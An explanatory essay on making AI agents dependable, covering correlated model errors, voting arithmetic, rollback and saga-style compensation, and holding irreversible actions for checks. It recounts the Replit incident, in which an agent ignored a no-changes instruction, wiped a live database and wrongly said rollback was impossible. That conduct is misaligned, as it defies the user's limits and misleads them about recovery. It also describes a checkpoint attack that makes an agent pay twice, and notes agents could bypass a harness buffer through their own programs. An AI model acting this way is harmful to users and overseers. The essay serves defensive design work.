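In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from points on a radar screen, whether to launch a missile against an incoming one. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

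In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language or a different company's agent didn't eliminate these shared failures.

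Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs reject them.

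Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That drop overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all failures, and the other 47 average 173. About 18 programs seem to have failed on largely the same 419 cases, and any group that contained two of them failed there too. Still, 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

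Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. A vote of three achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Most of the models are older, and the team left out problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved.

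Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models answered 568 forecasting questions, and the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. More accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

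Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong, and the majority answer from three runs is used. For simplicity, assume that runs that get the same task wrong give the same wrong answer. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from tasks that mislead every run, such as those with an ambiguous instruction. These make up 10% of all tasks. On the other 90%, each run must be wrong one time in nine to reach 20% overall, so the majority is wrong with probability

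0.1 + 0.9 × (3 × (1/9)² × 8/9 + (1/9)³) = 13.1%.

Five runs would lower this to 11.0%, but no number of runs could bring it below 10%. If all errors are shared, the vote is wrong on 20% of tasks, and the extra runs don't reduce errors.

An alternative is to run the agent twice and hand the task to a person if the results differ, much like a self-checking pair:

| Errors that all runs share | Vote of three is wrong | Pair gives an answer | Share of the pair's answers that are wrong |
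|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 68% | 5.9% |
| Half | 13.1% | 82% | 13.5% |
| All | 20% | 100% | 20% |

When errors are independent, the pair filters them well. When the two agents share half their errors, the pair passes 18% of the tasks to a person and still leaves more than one answer in eight wrong. Real agents would do somewhat better if they often made different mistakes on the same task. Either way, the comparison has to happen before any agent acts, because if three agents each book a flight and then vote, they have already bought three tickets.

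### Restoring what the agent changed

Researchers start each run from a clean copy of the computer. In real work, a failed attempt leaves changes behind, and the next attempt starts from them. Databases solve this by undoing incomplete transactions. An agent's changes are harder to undo because they are spread over its conversation, its long-term notes, files and outside services.

Many tools let users go back to an earlier point in the conversation. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this doesn't undo changes to files or requests sent to another company's server. If an agent deletes a file and the harness then removes the last ten messages, the file is still gone, and the model has no record of deleting it. In one experiment the paper cites, files and running programs could be restored because the system's state was saved after every step that changed them.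 A complete rollback also has to remove anything the failed attempt wrote into the agent's long-term notes, or the agent may later rely on it.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the conversation and the computer to the same earlier point but keeps a record of what went wrong. An ordinary rollback would erase that record, and the agent could then make the same mistake again. The method needs an environment that can save and restore its complete state, as a virtual computer can but an airline's booking system can't.

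For outside services, designers have revived the *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each one with an action that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but finds that no rental car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, divides its work into short transactions and decides whether to keep each one by measuring how severe the problem is. If it rejects one, a separate undo agent reverses the steps, using a list of everything the system has done.

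Compensation often doesn't fully restore the earlier state. The airline may charge €40 for the cancellation, and the last seat may have gone to someone else by the time the agent cancels. The compensating action can also fail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing is harder when agents work at the same time, because one may already have used what another needs to undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with long-term memory and finds that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

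### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software for its users. By his account in public posts, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It then wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

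The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the harness didn't enforce it. A separate development database enforces such a rule, because the agent can then wipe only test data. The backup worked because the platform had made it and the agent hadn't destroyed it. Like Schneider's stable storage, it was outside the part that failed.

The agent's statement about the rollback was also a content failure. A user who believed it might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand. The platform can look up whether a backup exists, so it should show this to the user directly.

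### Paying twice

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent pays the attacker and then asks a service the attacker controls for a receipt. The service sends a reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent, which has no record of having paid, pays again.

Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, just as Gray's backup processes recognised one by its sequence number. But a language model writes the request afresh each time and may invent a new reference number, so the second payment looks like a separate one. *ACRFence* examined 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once. It proposes recording irreversible actions in a log that survives the rollback. After a restart, the harness either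 reuses the recorded result or treats the action as deliberately new. A simpler precaution would be for the harness to create the reference number, so that the model can't change it.

The same problem arises without an attacker. If the connection breaks just after the agent sends a payment, the agent can't tell whether the bank received it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two reactions. The agent can try again and risk paying twice, or it can treat the outcome as unknown and ask the bank which payments it has recorded, which can prevent a double payment. Asking takes one extra request, but some services offer no way to ask.

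### Holding an action until it has been checked

Nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read, and money transferred to a fraudster is usually lost. Such actions have to be checked before they are carried out, so the harness can hold them in a buffer and release them only after the check. This is the closest an agent comes to Schneider's processors, which halt before a wrong result becomes visible. Schneider's checks covered only what passed through stable storage, but a buffer for agents also has to cover commands to the outside world, because they do the most harm. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which such a buffer reduced irreversible mistakes.

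For the flight to Lisbon, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment and states the flight number, date and price. Nothing leaves the harness yet.
2. The harness looks up the flight in the airline's system and compares the date and price with the user's request.
3. If they match, the harness sends the payment with a reference number of its own. Otherwise it returns the proposal to the agent or asks the user.
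4. After the payment, the harness reads the booking back from the airline's records.

The check compares the proposal with the airline's data and the user's words, so it doesn't rely on the agent's assessment of its own work. It would catch a wrong date or an invented price, but not the 5:40 a.m. departure that the user didn't rule out, unless the user saw the proposal.

Holding every action would make an agent too slow, so the harness needs to know which ones to hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* sorts actions by whether another action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sort whole applications in a similar way. Their highest tier includes health care and critical infrastructure, where harm may be irreversible, and scheduling is two tiers lower.

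Agents currently get little information about whether a tool call can be undone. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't state how to undo a call, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. A harness also can't rely on the labels unless the developer is trusted. Even a read-only call can cause harm that no rollback can reverse, such as revealing a customer's name in a search on an outside website.

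If a person has to approve each held action, too many requests can cause approval fatigue, which Syed and colleagues list among the risks of relying on human approval. Someone who sees 100 requests a day, 99 of them fine, will probably start to approve them without reading them. The agent can reduce this risk by arranging its work so that few actions need approval. For example, it could reserve a hotel room with free cancellation first and buy the non-refundable ticket last, when most problems would already have appeared.

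A buffer also works only for the routes the harness controls. An agent that can write and run its own programs could send the email from one of them, so the harness has to block those programs' network access as well.
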